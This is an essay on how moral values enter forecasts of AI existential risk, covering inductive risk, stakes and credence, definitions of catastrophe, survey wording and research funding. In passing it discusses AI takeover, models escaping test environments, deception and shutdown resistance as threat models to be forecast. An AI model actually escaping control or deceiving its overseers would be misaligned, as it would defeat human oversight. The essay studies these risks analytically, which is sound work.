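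This reply works, but the claims it defends may be too weak to be useful. "We can't rule out that AI will cause human extinction" is almost certainly true, but it would be true whether the probability was one in a million or one in three, and those probabilities call for very different policies. Someone deciding whether a precaution is worth taking needs at least a rough probability. Forecasters who want to be useful may therefore have to say things that could turn out to be wrong. They can reduce this problem by giving a range, such as 1% to 10%, and the assumptions behind it.

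### When the stakes overwhelm the evidence

Dressel tests Rudner's argument on an imaginary perfect scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts scientific progress above everything else. He concludes that this scientist could always decide without moral values, but should use them when two options are equally good for science. If one of two equally promising research models would also do more for public health, choosing between them by rolling a die would be perverse.

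He also objects to the idea that values are harmless as long as they only set the standard of evidence. If one error is far worse than the other, the standard may be so high or so low that evidence stops mattering. Suppose that missing a real danger from AI is a billion times as bad as a false alarm. A forecaster would then assert the danger whenever its probability was above about one in a billion. No foreseeable evidence could push the probability that low, so the forecaster will assert the danger whatever researchers discover, and listeners will learn nothing about AI from the assertion. They will also learn nothing from an enthusiast who values the benefits so highly that no realistic evidence would make them admit a danger.

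Dressel accepts that ethics may sometimes override scientific considerations, but he thinks scientists should then describe their choice as an ethical one. The forecaster in this example could say, "I think catastrophe is very unlikely, but it would be so bad that we should prepare for it." People who disagree about how bad it would be could still use the forecast.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists shouldn't use social values to set standards of evidence. They accept that scientific conclusions are always fallible, but deny that this makes moral judgements necessary. More evidence can eventually resolve disagreements about facts, whereas bringing in values may end the debate too early or add a disagreement that evidence can't resolve. This is a real danger in AI research, where people might never agree on whether a model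 is deceptive if they first had to agree on how much future generations matter.

### Whether stakes affect what a person knows

Uygun Tunç and Tunç describe the argument from inductive risk as an application of pragmatic encroachment, the thesis that practical stakes affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. The philosopher Jason Stanley defended a version of the thesis in 2005 with a pair of cases about a bank.

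Hannah and Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to deposit their pay. The queues at the bank are long, and it doesn't matter whether they make the deposit that day. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier, so she says she knows it will be open tomorrow. In a second case, she has the same memory, but an important bill is about to fall due and their account is almost empty. Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Hannah now says she doesn't know that the bank will be open, and her answer seems right even if the bank will be open.

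Stanley explained the difference by arguing that people should act only on what they know. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a related principle, that if you know something, your grounds for it are strong enough to justify acting on it. In the second case, Hannah's grounds aren't strong enough to justify driving home without making the deposit, so by this principle she doesn't know the bank will be open. If she did know it in the first case, on the same evidence, the stakes must have made the difference.

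Critics can reject the principle and say that Hannah knows the bank will be open but should still check. They can also say that she didn't know in either case, because knowledge requires more certainty than a two-week-old memory provides. Or "know" may express a stricter standard in serious conversations, in which case Hannah's own state hasn't changed.

The debate involves three separate claims with different implications for AI. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and is helping decide whether to launch a powerful system.

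| What the stakes affect | Hannah's case | The woman deciding on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She no longer knows that the bank will be open | She may not know that AI will be safe, even if it will be |
| Outright belief | She should stop treating the question as settled | She shouldn't simply believe that AI will be safe |
| Credence | She should think it less probable that the bank will be open | She should change her 5% |

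Only the last claim would change a forecast. The other two may limit what the woman can treat as settled, but they don't give her a reason to think AI more dangerous. She can think safety 95% likely without knowing that AI will be safe. These two claims apply equally to pessimists. Someone who is 95% confident that AI will kill everyone may not know it either, if acting on this belief would mean giving up cures for millions of people.

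Higher stakes can change what Hannah should do without changing her credence, because they increase what she would lose if the bank were closed. Suppose she is 95% confident that the bank will be open, and that queuing on Friday means a loss of 1. If missing the deposit would mean a loss of 5, going home has an expected loss of 0.25, so she should go home. If missing it would mean a loss of 1,000, going home has an expected loss of 50, so she should queue.

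### Whether stakes affect credence

The claim about credence is far more contested than the claims about knowledge and outright belief. One argument for it is that people often feel less confident when more is at stake. Hannah, for example, sounds less sure of the bank's hours once she remembers the bill. But a better explanation may be that the bill gives her a reason to think harder, and she then considers the possibility that the bank has changed its hours. That possibility was just as relevant before, and if she had thought of it then, she should have been equally doubtful.

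Another argument starts from the view that a person's evidence is everything they know. If stakes affect knowledge, they also affect evidence. When the bill is important, Hannah may no longer know even that the bank was open two weeks ago, since she could be misremembering. She would then have less evidence that it will be open tomorrow, so her credence should fall. The argument is valid, but someone who thinks it absurd that an unpaid bill could change the probability that a bank will be open can reject one of its premises, concluding either that stakes don't affect knowledge or that evidence isn't the same as knowledge.

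A more modest defence is that when the evidence doesn't support an exact number, forecasters can let the stakes guide their choice within the reasonable range. If that range is 1% to 10%, one cautious forecaster might choose 10%, but another who worries more about the harm from delay would choose 1%. Reporting the whole range would tell their audience more than either number.

Credences that vary with the stakes can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose an investor values every dollar equally, and her credence that regulators will ban an AI product is 5% when little is at stake and 10% when a lot is. She will sell for $5 a ticket that pays $100 if the ban happens, and buy for $10,000 a ticket that pays $100,000 if it happens. A trader buys 1,000 of the small tickets from her, one at a time, and sells her the large one. She receives $5,000 and pays $10,000. The payouts cancel out if the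 ban happens, and neither side owes anything if it doesn't, so she loses $5,000 either way.

If she noticed the growing total and raised her price, as a defender might suggest, she would charge more for the last small ticket than for the first, although she had learned nothing new about the ban. It is also unclear which credence she should have when she makes a small decision and a large one on the same afternoon. A fixed credence avoids both problems, and she can still account for any dislike of large losses when deciding how much to pay.

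Jeffrey's objection to assuming the worst applies here too, since people who fear catastrophe and people who fear delay would adjust their credences in opposite directions because of the stakes. A defender of the credence version could say that the larger loss should determine the direction, but people disagree about which loss is larger. Critics accuse longtermists of overestimating small probabilities because the stakes are high, though whether longtermists do this is an empirical question.

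### Counting the stakes twice

The clearest practical objection to adjusting credences for the stakes is that the stakes get counted twice, as they did when the alarmed forecaster advised the minister. Suppose there is a 1% risk of losing 1,000. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

Someone who thinks the loss is too serious for such a small number raises their credence to 5%. The expected loss becomes

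0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

Raising the probability of a loss of 1,000 from 1% to 5% because the loss is large counts its size twice. Someone who does this will pay 30 for a precaution that prevents the loss, although at 1% the precaution reduces the expected loss by only 10.

A cautious person might reasonably pay 50 to avoid a 1% risk of losing 1,000. But if they report their caution as a credence of 5%, an equally cautious colleague may add caution to the inflated number and pay far more than either of them would have thought reasonable.

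There can also be good reasons to move from 1% to 5%. Suppose a forecaster's model of AI development gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. She then realises that there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she thinks the risk is 41%. Her credence should be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

The expected loss is 50, and she hasn't counted anything twice. The high stakes may have led her to check the model, but the possibility that the model is wrong justifies the new number. She can test this by asking whether she would make the same correction to an equally doubtful forecast of something trivial, such as chip prices. If she wouldn't, the stakes are probably influencing her credence.

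Some forecasters may exaggerate on purpose because they expect the public to ignore a 1% risk. This changes what they say, but their own credence may still be 1%. Exaggerating is also likely to backfire. Once listeners suspect that forecasters multiply their numbers by five, they will divide by five, and so underestimate the risk when a forecaster gives an honest number.

### What stakes can properly change

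High stakes can justify gathering more evidence. Suppose again that the risk is 1% and that a precaution costing 30 would prevent the loss. A perfectly accurate test could show in advance whether the danger is real. If the loss is 100, going without both the test and the precaution has an expected cost of 1. With the test, a person would buy the precaution only in the 1% of cases where the danger is real, at an expected cost of 0.3, so the test is worth up to 0.7. If the loss is 1,000, going without both has an expected cost of 10, and the test is worth up to 9.7. Raising the loss tenfold makes the test almost 14 times as valuable, although the risk is still 1%. The same reasoning can justify spending far more on studying AI than on studying a less important technology that is equally likely to fail.

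High stakes can also affect when someone should speak. An employee who thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't wait until she is 95% sure before telling anyone, though she could reasonably wait that long to report a spelling mistake. She can tell her colleagues that she thinks the chance is 5%, and doesn't need to say that the model is dangerous to get their attention. If she expects a public statement to cause panic or help an attacker, the stakes may instead give her a reason to report her concern privately.

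Planning sometimes requires people to assume things they don't believe. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) distinguish belief, which is mostly involuntary, from acceptance, which is a chosen policy of treating a claim as true in one's reasoning. A security team could think there is only a 2% chance that a model will try to escape its test environment, but still accept for planning purposes that it will, and design barriers to stop it. The team should label this as an assumption, because readers of the plan might otherwise think the team expects the model to try to escape. An insurer pricing the same test should use the 2%, along with the team's estimate of how well the barriers work.

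## The case that the forecast quantities already contain values

Before a forecaster can give a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, she has to decide which futures would be catastrophes, and that depends on what she thinks is bad. If this is right, her forecast depends on her values however carefully she weighs the evidence, and she can't fully follow a separationist's advice to keep them out of the number.

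### Entanglement and mixed claims

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that many ordinary words describe and evaluate at the same time. When a historian writes that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty led to rebellions, other historians can check both claims. But they first need to know which of the king's acts were cruel, and they can't judge that by pain alone, since a surgeon may cause as much pain as a torturer. Putnam thought that nobody could identify the cruel acts without some grasp of what makes cruelty wrong, so we can't divide the word "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval.

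Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, makes a similar point about whole scientific claims. She calls a claim mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relationship and at least one of its variables is defined in a way that presupposes a value judgement. One example is that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Evidence could show this to be false, but researchers must first decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. That choice limits what they can find, because if they measure satisfaction with a questionnaire, they will never discover a constant complainer whose life is going well.

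Rudner argued that values enter science when scientists decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Alexandrova points out that even if scientists kept moral considerations out of that decision, a claim about well-being would still depend on a view about what makes a life go well. The claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe likewise depends on a value judgment about what counts as one. Jeffrey's solution of reporting only probabilities doesn't remove that judgment, because the forecaster still has to define the event being forecast.

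### What is measurable and what needs a valuation

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for "desirable" development. We could measure population, output and perhaps whether humanity could ever recover, but judging whether potential has been lost also requires a view of what that potential is for. Suppose the world permanently bans advanced technology. Someone who hopes for a few hundred million people farming in peace will think humanity has kept its potential, while someone who hopes for trillions of digital minds across the galaxy will think it has lost nearly all of it. Bostrom agrees with the second person, since he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if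 nobody dies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe does not use the word "potential". Apart from extinction, it counts only a collapse below set levels of world output or population, which an economist or a demographic historian could check in principle. But it leaves out a world of eight billion well-fed people under a permanent tyranny, which Ord would count.

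Deciding whether AI has taken over requires fewer value judgments. We could find out who commands the armies, who can switch the machines off and whose decisions prevail when people and AIs disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. They noted that some participants might not think this was bad. But if people could overrule AI advisers that serve them faithfully and never do, whether the advisers have taken over depends partly on what we think makes authority legitimate.

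Disempowerment is harder to separate from values. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports how likely the respondents thought "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was. We could measure what share of wealth people own, which decisions they can reverse and whether they could regain any power they had lost. But "similarly" requires respondents to compare disempowerment with extinction. A respondent who would rather die than be ruled by machines will include many more futures than one who thinks a comfortable life without political power is far better than death.

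Researchers can also measure parts of alignment, such as whether an AI follows instructions, accepts being shut down or deceives its users. It is harder to measure whether its goals are suitable. The AI Impacts survey summarised computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may carry out a request literally even when the person who made it wanted something else. What one person wants is a psychological fact, even if it is hard to discover. But if a government wants an AI to report dissidents and the dissidents want it to protect them, anyone who calls the AI aligned is taking a side on whose wishes it should follow.

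Forecasts of human-level or general AI depend less on values. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cost and chess performance can be measured, but people disagree about what makes a better teacher or judge. *Introducing LEAP*, which announces the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, describes a rapid-progress scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The Institute could instead ask whether an AI's novel will win the prize, but the answer would depend partly on how the jury feels about AI.

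### Four futures

These definitions can have a large effect even when nobody disagrees about events. Suppose three people agree on the probabilities of four possible futures and on every detail of each one. The first cares only that there are minds living good lives, whether or not they are human. The second cares about the survival of the human species. The third thinks humans must both survive and govern themselves.

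| Future | Probability | Doom if good lives matter? | Doom if the species matters? | Doom if human self-government matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, and no other minds live well | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs hold power and humans live well | 30% | No | No | Yes |
| Successors that humans endorse replace them | 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No great change | 50% | No | No | No |
| **p(doom)** | | **5%** | **20%** | **50%** |

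The highest p(doom) is ten times the lowest, but no experiment could narrow the gap, because the three people already agree on how likely each of the four futures is and would accept the same odds on a bet about any of them. Someone who shares Bostrom's view of stagnation might call the last future an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, though AI wouldn't have caused it.

A listener who doesn't know about these differences can misjudge the risk by a factor of ten. If she hears "50%" and imagines everyone dying, she will overestimate the probability of extinction. She may then support a precaution that prevents only extinction and isn't worth taking if that probability is only 5%. If she hears "5%" and cares about human self-government, she will underestimate the probability of losing it.

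### Christiano's list

In March 2023, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed several people's estimates of AI risk, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It listed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20%. The next month, Christiano published separate probabilities for different outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces.

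Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by systems that those AIs build. He added 9% for most humans dying from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible failures, such as a permanent dystopia or "unwise commitments". Together these gave a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

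He also gave an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover, which brings the total to 20% when added to the 9% from other causes. Using Christiano's list, someone who counts only mass death as doom could report 20%, someone who also counts any loss of control could report 31%, and someone who counts every ruined future could report 46%. The last category depends most on values, because it requires a view about which commitments are unwise and which societies are dystopias.

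These numbers no longer show what Christiano believes. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. His new view is most relevant to the old 22%. The report doesn't show whether he has also become more worried about most people dying, since he had thought that many people might survive a takeover.

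### Changing the wording of a survey

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three randomly chosen questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. For human inability to control advanced AI causing it, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. For AI advances causing it within 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. The first two medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when AI Impacts didn't ask the third question.

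The median for loss of control shouldn't be higher, because any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, and so can't be more probable. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar values. The wording seems to have changed the answers without any difference in values, perhaps because mentioning a specific cause made catastrophe easier to imagine.

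AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey argues that the results are robust because all three extinction questions, and a fourth about "extremely bad" outcomes, had medians of 5% or 10%. This is a fair reply to the objection that a single odd phrase produced the 5%. But the three extinction questions all ask about disempowerment as severe as extinction, and respondents must use their own values to decide what that includes. AI Impacts varied the cause and the deadline but not this wording, so we can't tell how much the answers depend on those value judgments. Individual answers also varied far more than the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. Some respondents may have disagreed about AI, and others about what counts as severe disempowerment.

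Questions about human-level AI produced a larger gap. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. This is surprising, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Answers to the question about tasks also varied with its format. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance answered 17 on average, but the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

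These surveys predate much of AI's recent progress, so they are now more useful as evidence about wording than as forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree because they were trained on similar data, including published surveys, so their agreement isn't good evidence that the question has one clear meaning.

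For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the same question to people attending a Harvard talk in March 2026 about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was 40–60%. Kestin and Soares think the added instruction may have raised the estimates, but so may the choice of audience, the use of ranges and the progress of AI since 2023. The instruction changes the event being forecast but not what counts as bad. Someone who expects governments to intervene successfully could answer 50% to this question and 5% to the original.

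Missing dates and conditions cause similar problems even in forecasts of extinction, which involve hardly any value judgment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three researchers' estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates could all be consistent with a single set of beliefs about AI.

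The way a model divides up the possibilities can also affect its risk estimate. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi notes that some ways of overseeing AI depend on safeguards that would already have failed. Allowing for this raises the risk to about 10.4%, even though no one's view of what is bad has changed.

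Some surveys ask about worry, which combines probability and value. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in 2024 what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. A researcher might give another answer because she thinks extinction is improbable, or because she thinks it is fairly likely but cares more about people who are losing their jobs now. The 3% is therefore compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%, or one much higher or lower.

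### Fixing the definition first

The obvious reply is to choose a definition and then forecast whether events will satisfy it. As Alexandrova explains, the philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar proposal for social science, distinguishing between endorsing an ideal and estimating how far something meets it. A psychologist can say that if well-being means functioning well across a whole life, happiness sometimes reduces it, without accepting that definition. Similarly, the three people who disagree about doom could all forecast existential catastrophe as the Institute defines it, even if none of them thinks the definition covers everything that matters.

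This reply answers much of the entanglement argument, because once the definition is fixed, the forecasters' values give them no further reason to raise or lower the number. Alexandrova herself describes a form of impartiality in which values help to choose the measures, methods and standards of evidence but do not further influence whether a scientist accepts the hypothesis. Separationists could easily accept most of this, although they would also want to keep values out of the standards of evidence.

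Alexandrova still objects to leaving the values to someone else, partly because value judgements keep coming up during the research, as they would for anyone deciding whether an AI's novel deserved a Pulitzer. The Institute's definition requires a similar judgement. If people gradually replace their bodies and brains with machines, a forecaster has to decide whether these successors are still human before she can say whether humanity has gone extinct. In the four-futures example, the Institute's definition gives 5% if the successors count as human and 20% if they don't.

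She also argues that scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly by studying orphans in institutions. The argument is less convincing for AI takeover, because nobody has observed people living under AI rule and researchers have had little chance to learn which forms of it would be tolerable.

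Forecasters could avoid choosing one definition by reporting a probability for each future and letting readers decide which ones count as doom. That would work for the three people in the example, but someone who cares about animals would want the future in which humans live well to be split by how the AIs treat other species. Forecasters can always make more distinctions, and they need a view about what matters to decide which ones deserve a separate forecast.

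The choice of a threshold can also hide a value judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. If these are meant to be equally bad, a death counts the same as a loss of $100,000. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, assuming business as usual. Forecasters could agree with all these estimates and still think existential catastrophe, as the Institute defines it, almost impossible. The forecasts of the Institute's sceptical and concerned groups were also much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes than on existential catastrophe. A legislator who asks for "the risk of catastrophe" could therefore get a high or a low number from the same experts, depending on which losses the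 person who chose the definition decided to count.

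## How values choose the questions, the researchers and the evidence

Once someone has settled on a definition of catastrophe, their values also affect which evidence they look for. Most separationists would accept that values may properly decide what people study but not what they find. But the choice of question can affect an estimate of AI risk even when nobody reasons badly.

### Weber on relevance and judgement

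The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this division in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). Every event has endless details and causes, so researchers can study only the few they find significant, and what they find significant depends on their values. They need not approve of what they find culturally significant, and Weber's examples are religion, money and prostitution. Once researchers have chosen a question, they must follow the same rules of evidence as everyone else. Their results should hold for people who reject their values, although "the degree to which they interest different persons varies," as Weber wrote.

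Hammersley (2017) defends Weber in *On the Role of Values in Social Research* by separating two principles. Value relevance means using practical values to choose and frame a question. Value neutrality means that the research aims only at factual knowledge. For example, people who want higher welfare payments and people who want lower ones both need to know how many people are poor and why the number changed. Similarly, AI's critics and its enthusiasts can both use a good measurement of how often models deceive people. Neutrality in this sense concerns the aim of the research, not its effects, so a neutral finding can still help one side.

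Weber wrote that scholars' ideals had often influenced even their conclusions about what caused what, without their admitting it. He also worried that they would forget how selective their approach was. He defended studying history through economics as a deliberately one-sided approach, but criticised enthusiasts who dismissed whatever economics couldn't explain as an accident. Someone who studies AI only as a possible cause of extinction could make a similar mistake by treating laws, competitors and public resistance as accidents, when these may be what prevents extinction.

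### Whose values should choose

Weber's argument leaves open whose values should decide what gets studied. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer is "well-ordered science". Under his 2001 definition, quoted in Concept Cartography's *well-ordered science*, such science should satisfy the preferences of the citizens of the society that practises it. Kitcher means the preferences they would have after an ideal discussion with one another. *Science’s Social Responsibility*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as a middle way between "vulgar democracy", in which science policy follows whatever citizens happen to want, and "elitism". The review objects that rejecting these two extremes lets Kitcher avoid the most plausible versions of each.

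Kitcher wants the public to defer to scientists within their expertise, but he thinks nobody is an expert on values, according to *Science in a Democratic Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An AI researcher may therefore know better than other citizens whether an experiment would work, but has no special authority on whether it deserves public money.

*Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher, 2009) applies the idea to medicine. It proposes moving research closer to a fair-share principle, under which each disease gets resources in proportion to the suffering it causes. This is harder to apply to AI because much of the suffering is hypothetical. Suppose AI's present harms are 10 on some scale and a catastrophe would be 1,000. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, its expected harm is 1, so under the principle present harms should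 get about 91% of the research money. If the probability is 10%, its expected harm is 100, and present harms should get about 9%.

Two people with the same values could therefore divide the money in opposite ways if their forecasts differ. The research is meant partly to improve those forecasts, so the first funders have to start from a guess. Unless they also pay someone to test it, that guess may determine what researchers study for years.

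### Who paid for the study of AI risk

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of this work. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data that people use to model AI timelines.

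Grants for forecasting have been much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million over three years for the Institute, partly to test forecasting techniques. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.1 million, which covers research on how to forecast existential risks. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a further $1.1 million for a panel of AI experts. These grants total about $17.5 million, or a ninth of the grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving also paid for forecasting tournaments on questions relevant to its other priorities. It closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

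The forecasting grants fit Weber's division fairly well. The funder chose the questions according to its priorities, but the Institute recruited sceptical forecasters as well as concerned ones, and the sceptics were free to give low numbers. Alignment research is different because it starts from the premise that there is a problem to solve. Researchers may learn a great deal about the danger by working on that problem, but their grants are meant to make AI safer rather than to measure how safe it already is.

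Someone who isn't a longtermist and cares only about people now alive could make the same grants if they expected powerful AI within a few years. Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one reason for spending more and faster, though the head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if timelines were long. So forecasts influence funding, and the research it pays for influences later forecasts.

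Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Donors who own shares in these companies might be more willing to fund research on how to make powerful AI safe than research on whether the companies should build it.

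### Evidence nobody gathered

Critics argue that longtermist funding has left other kinds of evidence uncollected. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation, receive "outsized resources". Their position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment-focused research, a figure its online notes take from a 2023 overview. Coefficient Giving committed more than that in August 2026 alone. AlgorithmWatch studies topics such as election misinformation, algorithmic discrimination and the effects of data centres on nearby communities.

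Part of this complaint is moral, since Loi and colleagues think violations of basic rights matter in ways that expected-value calculations leave out. They also make the empirical claim that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and so leave humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. They think that this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI and that longtermists may neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would require empirical research.

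If they are right, longtermists have failed by their own standards, because they have overlooked a cause of the outcome they most want to prevent. Existing estimates of existential risk may then also be too low, since they leave out a route to catastrophe. We can't tell which way an estimate is wrong until we know whether the missing evidence concerns dangers, which would raise it, or safeguards, which would lower it. Neglected evidence is therefore not in itself a reason to take extinction less seriously, though critics sometimes present it as one.

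*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risk, also argues for shifting attention from the worst possible consequences towards how AI fits into society, because every AI future has to develop from there. This is good advice for forecasters too, since the probability that an AI escapes human control depends partly on who uses it, for what, and who can switch it off.

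*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one with its own ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces this community through online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might read about superintelligence in a campus group, take a job at an AI company and keep up with research through the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand the culture to evaluate those claims.

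The study gives a plausible account of how shared values could affect what researchers read and whom they trust, but it doesn't measure any effect on their forecasts. It also deliberately leaves out a close comparison with other communities worried about AI, which may have similar habits. Whether a belief should be rejected because it came from such a community is a separate question. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's burdens by working outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths. For example, academics often have to persuade reviewers who don't share their interests.

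The main reply is that others neglected the subject. Coefficient Giving praises staff who worked on these problems "well before the rest of the world caught up". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that very little of the infrastructure needed to respond to AI has been built. A funder who pays for neglected research hasn't prevented anyone else from studying data centres or democracy. Critics can answer that talented researchers and public attention are limited, so a billion dollars for one subject will draw some of both away from other subjects.

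The neglect of a question may justify funding work on it, but it doesn't correct the resulting estimates. If only people worried about AI were willing to study its dangers, we should thank them and still ask what they didn't look for. According to the same recruitment post, a "tiny number" of advisers choose where most of the planned money goes. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. This saves time, but if both people overlook the same thing, it could affect a whole line of research.

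### When people search only for routes to disaster

A one-sided search can distort an estimate even if everything the researchers report is true. Suppose a team looks for ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and finds 10, each with an independent 2% chance of getting under way. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

The next year the team finds five more, and the figure rises to 26%.

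Nobody asked the team to study safeguards. If safeguards would independently stop each attempt 90% of the time, each route has only a 0.2% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the 15 routes together have a 3% chance. The team made no mistake about any single route, but a reader who takes 26% as the probability of catastrophe would overestimate it almost ninefold, because that figure leaves out safeguards. A team that studied only safeguards could underestimate the risk, by missing the routes that the safeguards don't cover or the ways in which several of them could fail together.

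Counting safeguards helps, but forecasters should also ask what the search would have found if the risk had been low. Suppose a woman has a 10% credence that AI is highly dangerous, and thinks that if it is, the team had a 90% chance of finding at least 10 plausible routes. If she assumes that the chance would be only 10% if AI were fairly safe, the discovery should raise her credence to 50%. But clever people can usually think of plausible disasters when someone pays them to. If the chance would still be 80%, her odds change from 1/9 to

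1/9 × 0.9/0.8 = 1/8,

which is a credence of 11%. The team's long list of routes should hardly change her mind.

She would learn more from a failed search. On the same assumptions, the team had a 10% chance of finding fewer than 10 routes if AI is highly dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't, so failure should lower her credence to about 5%. If researchers publish only their successful searches, readers will see only the results that raise their estimates of the risk. The same test should apply to the critics' chain from rights violations to collapse, since someone looking for ways that injustice could end civilisation would probably find one even if the danger were small.

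### Who enters the field

Values also influence who becomes an AI risk researcher. Suppose 400 people are divided into four groups of 100, according to whether their concern for the future is high or low and whether their estimate of the risk from AI is high or low. Concern and estimates are then unrelated. Everyone enters the field except those who are low on both, who see no reason to.

| Concern for the future | Estimate of risk | Enter the field | Stay out |
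|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 0 |
| High | Low | 100 | 0 |
| Low | High | 100 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 100 |
| **Share with high estimates** | | **67%** | **0%** |

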